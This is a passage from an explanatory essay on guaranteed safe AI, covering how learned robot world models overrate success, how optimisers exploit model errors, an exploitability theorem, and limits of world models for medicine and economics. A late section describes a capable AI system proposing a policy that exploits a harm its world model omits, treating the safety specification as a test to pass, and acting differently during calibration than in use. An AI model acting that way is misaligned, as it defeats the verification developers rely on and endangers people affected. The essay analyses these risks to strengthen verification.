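*P*₁ is how likely a video is given only the opening picture, and *P*₂ is the adjustment for the commands. Suppose 95% of the training videos that begin with a similar picture end in success, and the commands multiply the odds of failure by four. The odds of success are then 95 to 20, so about 83% of the generated videos show success. The commands would have to multiply the odds of failure by more than 19 for failure to become the more likely prediction.

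Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, provide some evidence that learned world models tend to predict success where reality brings failure. They found that a written description of the task could make the generated video depart from the robot's commands, so they gave their model, HF-WM, the same neutral sentence for every robot clip. They also trained it on altered commands. No recordings showed what those commands would have done, so automated judges scored whether the robot's motion matched the commands and whether the physics looked plausible.

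To isolate the effect of the altered commands, Tu and colleagues repeated the training without them. They measured how far the motion in each video departed from the commands. Including the altered commands reduced this error from 0.374 to 0.336 on failed runs but left it at 0.328 on successful runs. Practice on unusual commands therefore helped on failed runs, as the second explanation predicts. DreamTrue's developers used a similar method, with scores from a model trained on human reports of visible defects, such as an object that rises with the gripper after a missed grasp. Both methods can reward a video that looks plausible but is wrong.

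If these explanations are right, optimism should be worst when a policy behaves unlike those in the training data. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found this pattern. The training data included runs of the OpenVLA policy. The researchers evaluated OpenVLA and versions with random noise added to its commands, and compared the results with those from a simulator.

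| Policy | Success in simulator | Success in world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, best task group | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, worst task group | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with more noise | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with most noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the familiar policy's success rate in all four task groups and overestimated the rates of all three noisy versions. Random errors can't easily explain this, because they would pull high success rates down and low ones up, but here the model predicted 16% where the true rate was 47% and 50% where it was 9%. The samples were small, however, and the last row's overestimate is within the margin of error.

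So a model can underestimate how well familiar policies perform and overestimate how well unfamiliar ones do. An engineer who checked it only on familiar policies would wrongly conclude that its predictions are conservative.

### Strong correlations with real success rates

Despite these errors, video world models can compare policies well. Yin and colleagues evaluated 18 policies, each with 20 real runs and 50 runs in their model. The correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Tu and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.98 for six policies with 90 real runs each, and the predicted rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. This is useful to a developer choosing which policy to try first on a robot.

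Learned world models do not always overestimate success. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a new world model ranked eight policies in the same order as a simulator did, with a correlation of 0.99. An older model used for comparison underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points.

The 0.98 comes from a somewhat easier test than judging a policy that has never run. Tu and colleagues gave their model the commands recorded during the real runs. If a robot missed a grasp and tried again, the commands included the second attempt, which hinted that the first had failed. No such recording exists for a policy that is too dangerous to try. In *PlayWorld* and *PrimeSim*, the policies reacted to the generated video instead, which is closer to how an untried policy would have to be judged.

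### Why a good correlation doesn't certify a policy

The correlation between predicted and real success rates can be perfect even if the model overrates every policy. If the real success rates are 50%, 60% and 70%, and the model predicts 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is 1. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports a milder case, in which both world models tested tended to make tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although one tracked the differences between policies better.

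Rankings may also fail when a comparison mixes familiar and unfamiliar policies. Quevedo and colleagues correctly report that their world model preserved the order of the noisy policies, but it ranked the slightly noisy version of OpenVLA above the original. Averaged over the four task groups, the original succeeded in about 67% of simulator runs and 42% of world-model runs, while the slightly noisy version succeeded in 9% and 50%. The margin of error on the 50% is wide enough that this reversal could be chance, but the world model clearly did not reproduce the large difference between the two policies in the simulator.

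An overall success rate also gives little information about how a policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared predictions for five policies by type of failure. The model with the highest correlation for success rates, 0.597, reached only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a guide to building such evaluators, lists the risk profile among the things a world model should preserve, but its main measure is the correlation of success rates.

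Rare failures barely affect any of these measures. Suppose a policy does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, and the world model never shows it. The omission changes the predicted success rate by 0.1 percentage points, far less than the average error of 2.4 points in the best real-robot comparison. The 90 real runs would probably miss the danger too, so comparing the prediction with them wouldn't reveal the omission. A model can be accurate enough to distinguish the policies in *PrimeSim*, which succeeded between 29% and 85% of the time, but not accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

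More runs in the model help only if it sometimes produces the failure. Enough runs will reveal a dangerous failure that the model produces half as often as it should, but no number of runs will reveal one that it always leaves out, as the racing car's first LiDAR model left out lost reflections. Choosing the policy that scores best in the model can make this problem worse, because the search may favour policies whose failures the model leaves out.

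A more relevant test is to collect real failures and count how many the model reproduces. As with crash-free runs, if the model reproduced all of about 300 failures, that would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of failures drawn from the same source. The test wouldn't cover kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

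## Can a policy pass verification by exploiting the model's errors?

A policy can pass verification by exploiting the model's errors unless the model allows everything the real system could do. Every learned model makes some mistakes that favour a policy and others that count against it. When an engineer searches for the policy with the best predicted outcome, or for one that a verifier will accept, the search tends to end at a policy that benefits from the mistakes. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it requires no bad intent. The video models overrate success on average, but exploitation can happen even if a model's errors average out to zero.

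### How selection alone creates optimism

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 plans, each with a true value of 0. A model scores them, and its errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores average about 0, so the model doesn't overestimate the plans overall. But the highest score averages about 3.2, so an engineer who picks that plan and trusts its score will overestimate its value by about 3.2 on average.

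Searching more plans widens the gap, but slowly. The best score averages about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 4.9 with a million.

In practice some plans are better than others, so the search still helps. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 4.6, and the plan with that score is worth about 2.3. That is far better than a plan picked at random, but half of the predicted value comes from model error.

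The engineer can get an unbiased estimate by rescoring the chosen plan with a second model whose errors are unrelated to the first model's. The estimate is no longer unbiased if the engineer keeps trying new plans until one does well in both models, because the search then selects for errors in both.

This example is also mild because its errors follow a bell curve. A learned model may be accurate where it had plenty of data and very wrong elsewhere, so its errors on a few plans can be enormous. *Simulation Distillation* (2026), a paper on training world models in simulation and adapting them to real robots, warns that a planner will exploit model errors "wherever coverage is weak".

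### Generating candidates until one passes

A verifier accepts or rejects controllers instead of scoring them, but selecting the ones it accepts has much the same effect. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 controllers, of which 100 are actually safe. The world model leaves out a hazard, so 2% of the 900 unsafe controllers are safe in the model. The verifier makes no mistakes about the model, so it accepts the 100 safe controllers and 18 unsafe ones. About 15% of the accepted controllers are unsafe, although every proof is valid.

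Now suppose the task is harder and only 10 of the 1,000 controllers are safe. With the same model and verifier, those 10 pass along with about 20 unsafe ones, so two thirds of the accepted controllers are unsafe. A developer who discards many candidates before one passes should therefore have less confidence in the one that passes, because a low pass rate suggests that safe candidates are rare.

If the AI system proposes its candidates independently, the first accepted controller is equally likely to be unsafe whether it was the third candidate or the three-hundredth. But if the system learns from the rejections, training shifts its proposals toward whatever passes. If controllers that benefit from the missing hazard are easier to find than safe ones, the unsafe share of the accepted controllers will then rise.

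With a model that over-approximates reality, the 2% becomes zero, and no unsafe controller can pass however long the search runs. But the over-approximation has to hold for every controller the search might propose. The robot arm models that left out delay covered all the recorded movements but didn't meet this requirement. Forceful corrections look harmless without delay, so the search chose settings that made the real arm unstable.

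### Models that rank two policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a search can avoid this problem. It measures a policy by the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

*J*(*π*) = average of (*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …).

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and *γ* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Let *J* be a policy's value in reality and *Ĵ* its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, *π* and *π*′, such that

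*J*(*π*) > *J*(*π*′) and *Ĵ*(*π*′) > *Ĵ*(*π*).

In other words, *π* is really better, but the model ranks *π*′ higher. The definition follows a 2022 definition of reward hacking by Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and others. In reward hacking, an optimiser does well by a flawed measure of success. For every case of model exploitation, there is a faulty reward that would reverse the same ranking even with a perfect model. An error in the world model can therefore do the same damage as an error in the specification.

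The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This remains true if the search considers only near-optimal policies, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

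On any rich set of policies, the theorem rules out a coarse model that an engineer might hope for, one that treats some unequal policies as equally good but never ranks a pair the wrong way round. The theorem may sound circular, since two models that don't rank policies identically must disagree about some pair, but they could have disagreed only about ties.

The proof uses the gradient of each value, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves it fastest. Suppose an engineer can adjust two action probabilities. In the model, the value rises at a rate of 1 with the first probability and doesn't depend on the second. In reality, the rates are 1 and 0.2. If the engineer raises the first probability by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.1, the value goes up by 0.01 in the model but down by 0.01 in reality, so the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order.

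We can find such a change whenever the two gradients point in different directions, even slightly. If they instead point the same way at every policy in the region, they do so at all policies, because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The two models then rank all policies identically.

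Some imperfect models are not exploitable, despite the paper's title. In one of its examples, a model mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% pure chance and still ranks a simple family of policies correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply to a short, fixed list of controllers, because such a list doesn't contain all the small variations on any of its members. Two different models may well rank three controllers in the same order, but the paper doesn't establish what conditions would guarantee that such models exist.

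The results assume finite numbers of states and actions, while cars and robots move continuously. More importantly for verification, the results concern rankings, and they don't refute a safety proof that uses a sound over-approximation. The brake model that allowed any deceleration from 4 to 6 metres per second squared shows the difference. On a dry day, a brake that triggers 11 metres from the wall is safe and gets the car to its destination sooner than one that triggers at 13. Under the model, the 11-metre trigger fails verification and the 13-metre one passes, so the model ranks the worse policy higher for that day. The car arrives later, but it still stops before the wall. An engineer who needs only a safe policy can tolerate many wrong rankings of this kind.

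### The safe horizon

Many of the reversals that the theorem guarantees are tiny, like the 0.01 in the example above. The paper therefore also considers reversals larger than some tolerance *ε*. A model is *ε*-exploitable if there are two policies for which reality prefers one by more than *ε* and the model prefers the other by more than *ε*. This is impossible as long as 1/(1 − *γ*) is no greater than

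*H* = [(1 + *ε*) + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)] / 2.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), is roughly the number of steps whose rewards matter. The safe horizon, *H*, is the longest effective horizon for which the guarantee holds. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and *ε* is in the same units. The model's error, *δ*, is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions over all states and actions.

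With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With *δ* = 0.0001, it is 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model with a hundredth of the error. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 101 steps in about ten seconds. Planning an hour ahead with the same tolerance would require *δ* to be less than one billionth.

The error has to shrink this quickly partly because *ε* stays fixed while the total possible reward grows with the horizon. If the designer instead tolerates reversals worth a fixed share of that total, then by the same proof the error only has to fall to about a tenth when the horizon grows tenfold.

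The derivation is short. Write *h* for the effective horizon. An earlier result, the simulation lemma, limits how far any policy's value in the model can be from its value in reality:

*B* = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)*δ*).

If *π* does better than *π*′ by more than *ε* in reality, but worse by more than *ε* in the model, then the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2*ε*. Those errors can add up to at most 2*B*, so a reversal of that size is possible only if *B* is greater than *ε*. Setting *B* equal to *ε* and solving for *h* gives the safe horizon.

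A simple machine shows that the limit can't be improved. The machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. In the model, action A is harmless and action B breaks the machine 1% of the time, but in reality the effects are swapped. With an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A is worth 11 in the model but 10 in reality, and the values for always choosing B are the reverse. A is therefore better by exactly 1 in the model and worse by exactly 1 in reality, and with any longer horizon this difference would exceed the tolerance.

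The guarantee still allows an engineer to lose more than *ε* by following the model. Suppose that in the model both actions break the machine 1% of the time, and A looks slightly better. In reality, A breaks it 2% of the time and B never does. The model's error is still 0.01, but the engineer who chooses A gets about 9.2 instead of 11. This loss of 1.8 doesn't count as a reversal of more than 1, because A looks only slightly better in the model. At the safe horizon, the loss can't exceed 2*ε*.

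The formula is also hard to apply to a physical machine. An engineer would need to know the worst error over all states and actions, which measurements alone can't establish. Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two states are. If a model always places a car one centimetre from its true position, its predictions never match reality exactly, so *δ* is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + *ε* steps. An engineer could still use that model to brake safely by adding a centimetre to the stopping distance. For such systems, the earlier bound on how errors grow from step to step is more useful.

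### Training and planning inside learned models

In some world models, a robot can succeed by doing something impossible. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) give the example of a maze in *RENEW*, where the learned model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach its goal in 3 steps instead of 7. If people judge the two routes by how well they accomplish the task, they may prefer the impossible one and reinforce the error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore ask which route is more realistic and use the answers to correct the model.

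In the experiments, a program with access to the true maze generated the answers. For 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. The method concentrates the comparisons where an ensemble of models disagrees. Spreading them evenly gave 93.2%. These figures measure the model's accuracy, and the experiment didn't test whether a planner exploited the errors before the repair or stopped doing so afterwards.

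Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, worked with policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They trained the policies by reinforcement learning inside a video world model, where a policy could earn a reward for a success that appeared only because the video was wrong. To counter this, they trained another network to rate how unreliable each short clip is, from 0 to 1, and reduced the reward accordingly:

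adjusted reward = (1 − *α* × unreliability) × reward,

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. They then measured success rates in the simulator that the world model imitates.

| Training | Average success in simulator |
|---|---|
| No training in the world model | 48.7% |
| WMPO, an earlier method | 56.8% |
| WoVR, an earlier method, simplified | 60.9% |
| HaWMPO | 63.7% |

The results suggest that false successes do some harm, since discounting them helped. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often a policy earned a reward for a false success, and HaWMPO's lead over WoVR is small. They used a version of WoVR without the step that updates the world model as the policy changes, and they chose *α* separately for each group of tasks. On a real humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

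The table also shows that a policy can learn useful behaviour from an imperfect model even if it also learns to exploit the model's errors. WMPO, which has no such correction, still raised the success rate by about 8 points.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for exploitation and found little. Their method improves a robot's planned actions by following the gradient of the predicted reward. On a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, they found that predicted rewards differed only slightly from those received. They attribute this to the short planning horizon and to replanning at every step, which lets the planner correct for earlier model errors.

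Their planner also does little searching, since at each step it considers only five candidate plans and improves each once. When Spieler and Behnke tried longer horizons and more rounds of improvement on other tasks, performance sometimes fell, and they suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason. We'd expect this if searching harder finds more of the model's errors.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested whether a more precise optimiser exploits a model's errors more. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, using a world model trained only on old recordings. One planner started from a sampled plan and refined it using gradients. The others drew tens of thousands of random action sequences and refined the best ones.

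All the planners overestimated their reward by about 2 units, a large error given that they collected only about 0.5 to 1.3 units per episode in the main comparison. The gradient-based planner's overestimate was no larger than the others', so Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more. Younger attributes the shared overestimate to the way the model learned long-term values, which favours the better outcomes in the data. But selection may have contributed too, because every planner chose the highest-scoring plan out of many. Separating the two causes would require checking the model's predictions for plans that were not selected using the model.

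The model predicted safety much better than reward. Between 21% and 25% of episodes ended in a violation, but at least 93% of the violations followed a plan that the model had predicted would break the safety rule. In most of these cases the planner had failed to find an acceptable plan and had no fallback. When a plan satisfied the rule in the model, a violation soon followed in about 1 in 2,000 steps, compared with about 1 in 30 when it didn't. A model can therefore greatly overestimate reward and still be useful for predicting danger.

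### Ensembles, penalties and worst cases

One remedy is to train several models on the same data, each starting from different random weights. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful but often disagree where data are scarce. Averaging their scores also reduces how much picking the highest-scoring plan exaggerates its value. With five models whose errors are independent, the highest-scoring of the 1,000 worthless plans in the earlier example would score about 1.4 on average instead of 3.2.

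This assumes that the models make different mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the average is still about 2.5, and if they all make the same errors, the ensemble doesn't help at all. Models trained on the same recordings are likely to share the most important omissions. If an ensemble is trained on drives in dry weather, its models' predictions of how a car brakes may match perfectly and still be wrong for a wet road.

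A planner can also subtract a penalty wherever the models disagree:

score = predicted reward − *λ* × disagreement.

The number *λ* determines how cautious the planner is. A stricter variant, MOReL, treats any highly uncertain step as the end of the run, so a plan gains nothing by going there. Both approaches assume that the measure of uncertainty is high wherever the model is badly wrong. Because the planner searches for the best penalised score, it tends to favour plans that exploit errors the measure misses.

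Such a penalty can discourage good plans as well as those that exploit errors, and Spieler and Behnke's results with it are mixed. When they removed it from their own planner, scores fell slightly on three of four tasks and rose on the fourth, but every change was within the variation between runs. When they added it to the planner of TD-MPC2, an established method, the average score on eight humanoid robot tasks fell from 761 to 166. Most of the loss came from one reaching task, where the score dropped from 5,037 to 399.

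Too large a safety margin can make a robot less safe. Younger's planners had to keep a set distance, or margin, from hazards. On the easier task, a larger margin always helped. With the gradient-based planner, the share of episodes that ended in a violation fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a margin of half a metre. On a more crowded course, it fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with 10 or 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% with half a metre. At half a metre, the planner often couldn't find any plan that kept the required distance, but it still had to act.

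Worst-case planning replaces the single model with a set of models and judges each policy by the one in which it does worst. The planner chooses the policy *π* that achieves

max over *π* of [min over models *M* in the set of *J*ᴹ(*π*)],

where *J*ᴹ(*π*) is the policy's value in model *M*. If the real system is in the set, no policy can do worse in reality than its worst-case score. This holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for whichever one the search selects. The brake model with decelerations from 4 to 6 works in this way.

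The guarantee depends on the real system being in the set of models. A larger set makes this more plausible but lowers the worst-case scores, and at some point no policy is acceptable. An ensemble is usually a poor choice of set for a guarantee, because there is no reason to expect any of five trained networks to match the real system exactly.

Steering is another way to get pessimistic predictions from a single model. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video world model toward bad outcomes while keeping the robot's commands fixed. Some runs that succeeded in reality failed in the steered videos, and many of these involved risky behaviour that may have succeeded only by luck. A developer can use the steered videos to find policies that succeed even when things go somewhat wrong. However, steering can only produce failures that the video model can generate.

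### Searching the model for failures

Selection is less dangerous when the search is for failures instead of successes. Model errors then produce false alarms, which the engineer can discard after checking them in a better simulator or on the real system. *DreamTest* (2026) looks for situations in which an AI agent fails, using a world model as a substitute for a simulator because it takes fewer resources. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for ordinary inputs that lead the world model itself to wrong predictions.

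Such searches are useful only if the failures they find also occur on real machines. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this from robot arms, although they predicted failures from edited camera images instead of a world model. They predicted how much a policy's performance would drop under twelve unusual conditions. In more than 500 real trials, the actual success rates differed from the predicted ones by less than 19 percentage points on average. This is too imprecise to certify a policy, but it was good enough to guide data collection. Further training on data from the conditions where they predicted the worst performance made the policies two to seven times as successful.

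World models can also help detect failures while a robot is working. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) flag a likely failure of a two-armed robot when the world model's predictions become highly uncertain, so they don't have to list every way the robot could fail. Detecting failures during operation is a different task from predicting them in advance, and success at it doesn't establish that a failure found by searching a model would also happen on the robot.

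### Optimisers, attackers and capable AI systems

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes failures that arise without an attacker from deliberate manipulation. It illustrates the first kind with a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's model predicts a clear path, the planner picks that path, and the robot can't stop in time to avoid a collision.

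An ordinary optimiser that scores policies only with a learned model has no other information about reality, so it can't distinguish a model error from a real opportunity. It moves toward an error only if the error improves the score. Engineers can often reduce this exploitation by searching less, gathering data from the states the chosen policies visit, or checking the final policy with a model not used in the search.

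An outside attacker can choose the conditions under which the system operates, which undermines statistical guarantees in particular. Suppose a model error bound holds in 99.9% of runs that resemble the calibration data. An attacker who can recreate the conditions of the other 0.1% at will could make the bound fail every time. A worst-case bound still holds if the attacker can't push the system outside the conditions it covers.

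The attacker may also tamper with the model. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how corrupted training data or sensor readings can make a dangerous future look safe. If developers use a compromised model to generate training data, the fault can spread to many policies that never encountered the original attack. If they use it as a safety checker, an unsafe action can appear certified. Proof checking doesn't prevent this, because a proof can be valid for a corrupted model. Developers would have to protect both the data and the model, and record where they came from.

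A capable AI system may know things about the world that the model leaves out. Suppose one policy in a million causes a harm the model omits, and that policy scores no better than average. Nothing in the score would steer an ordinary optimiser toward it, and a random sample of 1,000 candidates would include it only about 0.1% of the time. An AI system that knows about the omission could propose the policy on the first attempt, together with a valid proof. This concern rests on argument, since none of the experiments above involved an AI system that knew where its world model was wrong.

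The AI system might propose the policy without intending harm, because the policy achieves a user's goal faster and the system treats the safety specification as a test to pass. Whatever the motive, calibration data would be poor evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the model's errors, because if the system behaves differently during calibration and in use, the two sets of runs aren't exchangeable and the statistical guarantee no longer applies.

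This matters for guaranteed safe AI because its proponents want to let untrusted AI systems search for policies and proofs. A sound over-approximation would make that safe, since its guarantee holds whatever the AI system knows. Without one, developers can reduce the risk by restricting the system to a small set of simple policies, which leaves it fewer ways to exploit anything the model omits. They also have to be careful about who writes the world model, because an AI system that helped draft it may have left out effects that its own policies depend on.

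## Can a world model cover an open-ended world?

If a world model over-approximates everything an AI system could bring about, developers can safely let an untrusted system search for policies, because no unsafe policy will pass verification. For a brake, engineers can build such a model by widening a few ranges. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can do the same for a system that advises patients or governments, and some proponents partly agree.

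### What control engineers can take for granted

Control verification relies on four conditions that engineers rarely state. First, the list of state variables is fixed. Second, those variables stay within a bounded region, which the verifier can divide into cells. Third, engineers can repeat a test from the same starting conditions. Fourth, the surroundings don't adapt to the policy; for example, a wall stays in place when a car learns to avoid it.

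| Condition | Automatic brake | AI that gives medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of variables | Distance, speed, height of the sun | The patient's body, other medicines, what the patient understood and did next, and so on |
| Bounded region | Up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second | Any question a person can type |
| Repeatable tests | Same start, same road | No patient can start the same illness twice |
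| No adaptation | The obstacle stays where it is | Patients and doctors change their habits as they come to rely on the advice |

The list of variables can be incomplete even in a simple setting. Dalrymple and colleagues write that engineers have built adequate world models by hand where they know or control the surroundings. They cite 2020 work by Ivanov and colleagues as an example, but that team's racing car crashed because its hand-written sensor model left out lost reflections.

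### A medical adviser and an economic one

Dalrymple and colleagues propose applications for guaranteed safe AI, including a medical agent that would diagnose diseases and recommend treatments. Its world model would describe human physiology, disease, and environmental factors that contribute to illness.

Suppose this agent tells a patient to take 3 grams of a painkiller a day, and the most anyone can safely take is 4 grams. A proof based on a model of the body shows that the advice is safe. But the patient also takes 2 grams of the same ingredient in a cold remedy, for a total of 5 grams. The proof is valid, and the model of the body may be perfect, but the model doesn't include what else the patient takes.

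So the fixed list of variables fails first. The bounded region and the repeatable tests depend on that list, because a region is a range of values for the listed variables, and a test counts as repeated only if those variables start with the same values. The engineer can add a variable for other medicines, but the patient might also give the tablets to a child, or put off seeing a doctor because the pain has gone. Each omission is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it, but nobody knows how long the list must be before the remaining omissions are rare enough for a guarantee.

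With economic advice, the first problem would probably be adaptation. An adviser to a central bank can start from a standard list of variables that includes interest rates, prices and employment. But firms and households change their behaviour when policy changes, so a pattern in the old data may disappear as soon as the bank acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that economists then used to evaluate policies.

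Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from traffic. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely, but that record is no longer good evidence of safety if human drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. The paper uses this example to show the limits of testing, but it applies equally to a world model fitted to the drivers' earlier behavior.

### Known physics and unknown starting conditions

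Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers several critics, including Andrew Dickson. In an essay against the approach, Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a proof could start, so any proof would concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers proved properties of its onboard software, but no proof covered the landing itself.

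Some people who work on formal proofs accept this limit. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, proofs give assurance that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, thinks part of the scepticism comes from misunderstandings about physics. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (Omohundro, 2024), he offered to explain how engineers' models draw on fundamental physics and experimental data. Jobst Heitzig replied that every model is wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what a guarantee about a model guarantees.

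The position paper has a good answer for physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate within certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, seems to have no bearing on today's AI systems. They suggest building a simpler model and proving that it is a sound abstraction of those theories. The specification would also require the AI system never to push events outside the domain where the theories hold.

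Soundness has an exact meaning here. Let *x* be a real state and *a*(*x*) the set of simpler descriptions that fit it. Let *f* give the states that can really follow, and let *g* give the descriptions that the model allows next. Leaving probabilities aside, the abstraction is sound if, for every *x*,

*a*(*f*(*x*)) ⊆ *g*(*a*(*x*)).

For example, a model might describe a room by its temperature to the nearest degree instead of tracking every molecule. The model is sound if it allows every temperature the room could actually have next.

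Dalrymple and colleagues expect producing and checking such a proof to take an immense amount of computation. It would settle doubts about the laws but not about the starting conditions. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that the laws leave open. The laws also leave open whether the patient has a cold remedy at home, so a sound model would have to allow both possibilities.

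Dickson considers the missing data a serious obstacle, since a proof about the world would need detailed and complete measurements of the relevant parts of it. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data. A model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and that may be enough for safety. This is correct, and the brake model with a range of decelerations worked this way, but somebody still has to justify the 50-degree limit.

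Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the developers did it by adding three imaginary springs. The robot could then beat most human players, but Ammann notes that nobody has certified an error bound for the springs. A rough model can therefore be enough for good play in table tennis, where an error loses a point.

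### Testing a virus without simulating a body

The most detailed example in the debate concerns synthetic DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation, which would pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the two could let the virus through a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair can, the virus can't infect a person, so there is no need to model the lungs or the immune system.

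This illustrates over-approximation well, because it replaces an infeasible simulation with a long but finite list. Ammann accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since they enter cells too.

The test may still miss dangerous viruses. HIV usually needs two different human proteins to enter a cell, so a test that checks one viral protein against one human protein at a time could miss it. The remedy is to check combinations, but 10 viral proteins and 5,000 human surface proteins make 50,000 pairs and about 125 million combinations of one viral protein with two human ones.

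The specification is also narrower than "harmless". A virus that destroys crops would pass the test. So would a virus that infects bacteria and gives them a toxin gene, which is how the diphtheria bacterium acquires its toxin. Modelling infection of a human cell is difficult but bounded, whereas modelling every way a virus could hurt people would again require an endless list of variables.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes a way to avoid the prediction altogether. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. The proof would need a model of the machine and of anyone who might tamper with it, but not of human biology. The board would judge the biology instead, but its members can make mistakes, and new therapies would have to wait for approval. In the position paper's more ambitious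 example, an AI agent verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

### Distributions over world models

When several theories fit the evidence, the verifier can use all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose Bayesian world models, which give each theory *T* a probability in light of the data *D*. The probability that a plan causes harm is then a weighted average:

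*P*(harm | plan, *D*) = sum over *T* of *P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(harm | plan, *T*).

This could keep trained models from being confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, as they often are. Suppose all the braking data come from dry roads. Under one theory, the brakes always work equally well. Under another, which has a probability of 10%, they weaken in the rain. Both theories fit the data. If a plan to brake late on a wet road is safe under the first theory and certain to end in a crash under the second, averaging over the theories gives a 10% chance of a crash. The verifier therefore rejects the plan, even though the data include no wet roads.

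However, this works only if the theory about rain is among the candidates. If it isn't, the calculated risk is zero. Exact Bayesian calculation is usually intractable, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximations that improve with more computation. These converge to the correct probabilities for the candidate theories, given the data, but more computation doesn't add a theory that the modelling language can't express. Even if the language can express every theory, the program still has to find the relevant one among an enormous number.

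Strict guarantees also depend on theories that most experts would dismiss. If a plan is certain to cause harm under a theory with a probability of one in 10,000, the total risk is at least one in 10,000, however safe the plan is under every other theory. To show that the risk is at most one in a million, the developer would have to get the probabilities of such theories right. Past trials may offer some guidance for a new medicine, but there is no past record for the first AI system that advises a whole government.

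Heitzig, writing to Omohundro, doubts that probabilistic models suit human behaviour or unique large-scale events. Heitzig suggests reasoning about the worst case instead.

### Sets of possible human behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree about human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable, and they note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. For cases like this they propose nondeterminism, in which the model lists possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier then has to prove the plan safe for every behaviour listed.

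Chess shows why this can work. The rules cover every move an opponent can make without describing how the opponent thinks. A player who can force checkmate in three moves can do so against a beginner or a grandmaster. Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to make the related point that the rules of a domain can be much simpler than a good policy for it.

But nobody has written down all the ways a patient can behave. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted and received an offer of co-authorship. Hatfield-Dodds nonetheless called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be tight enough to prove anything useful.

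We can see the difficulty in the painkiller example. Let *d* be the dose the AI recommends, in grams per day. Suppose the model covers patients who take up to *k* times that dose and up to *s* grams from other products. The total stays within the 4-gram limit if *kd* + *s* ≤ 4, so the largest dose the verifier can approve is (4 − *s*)/*k*.

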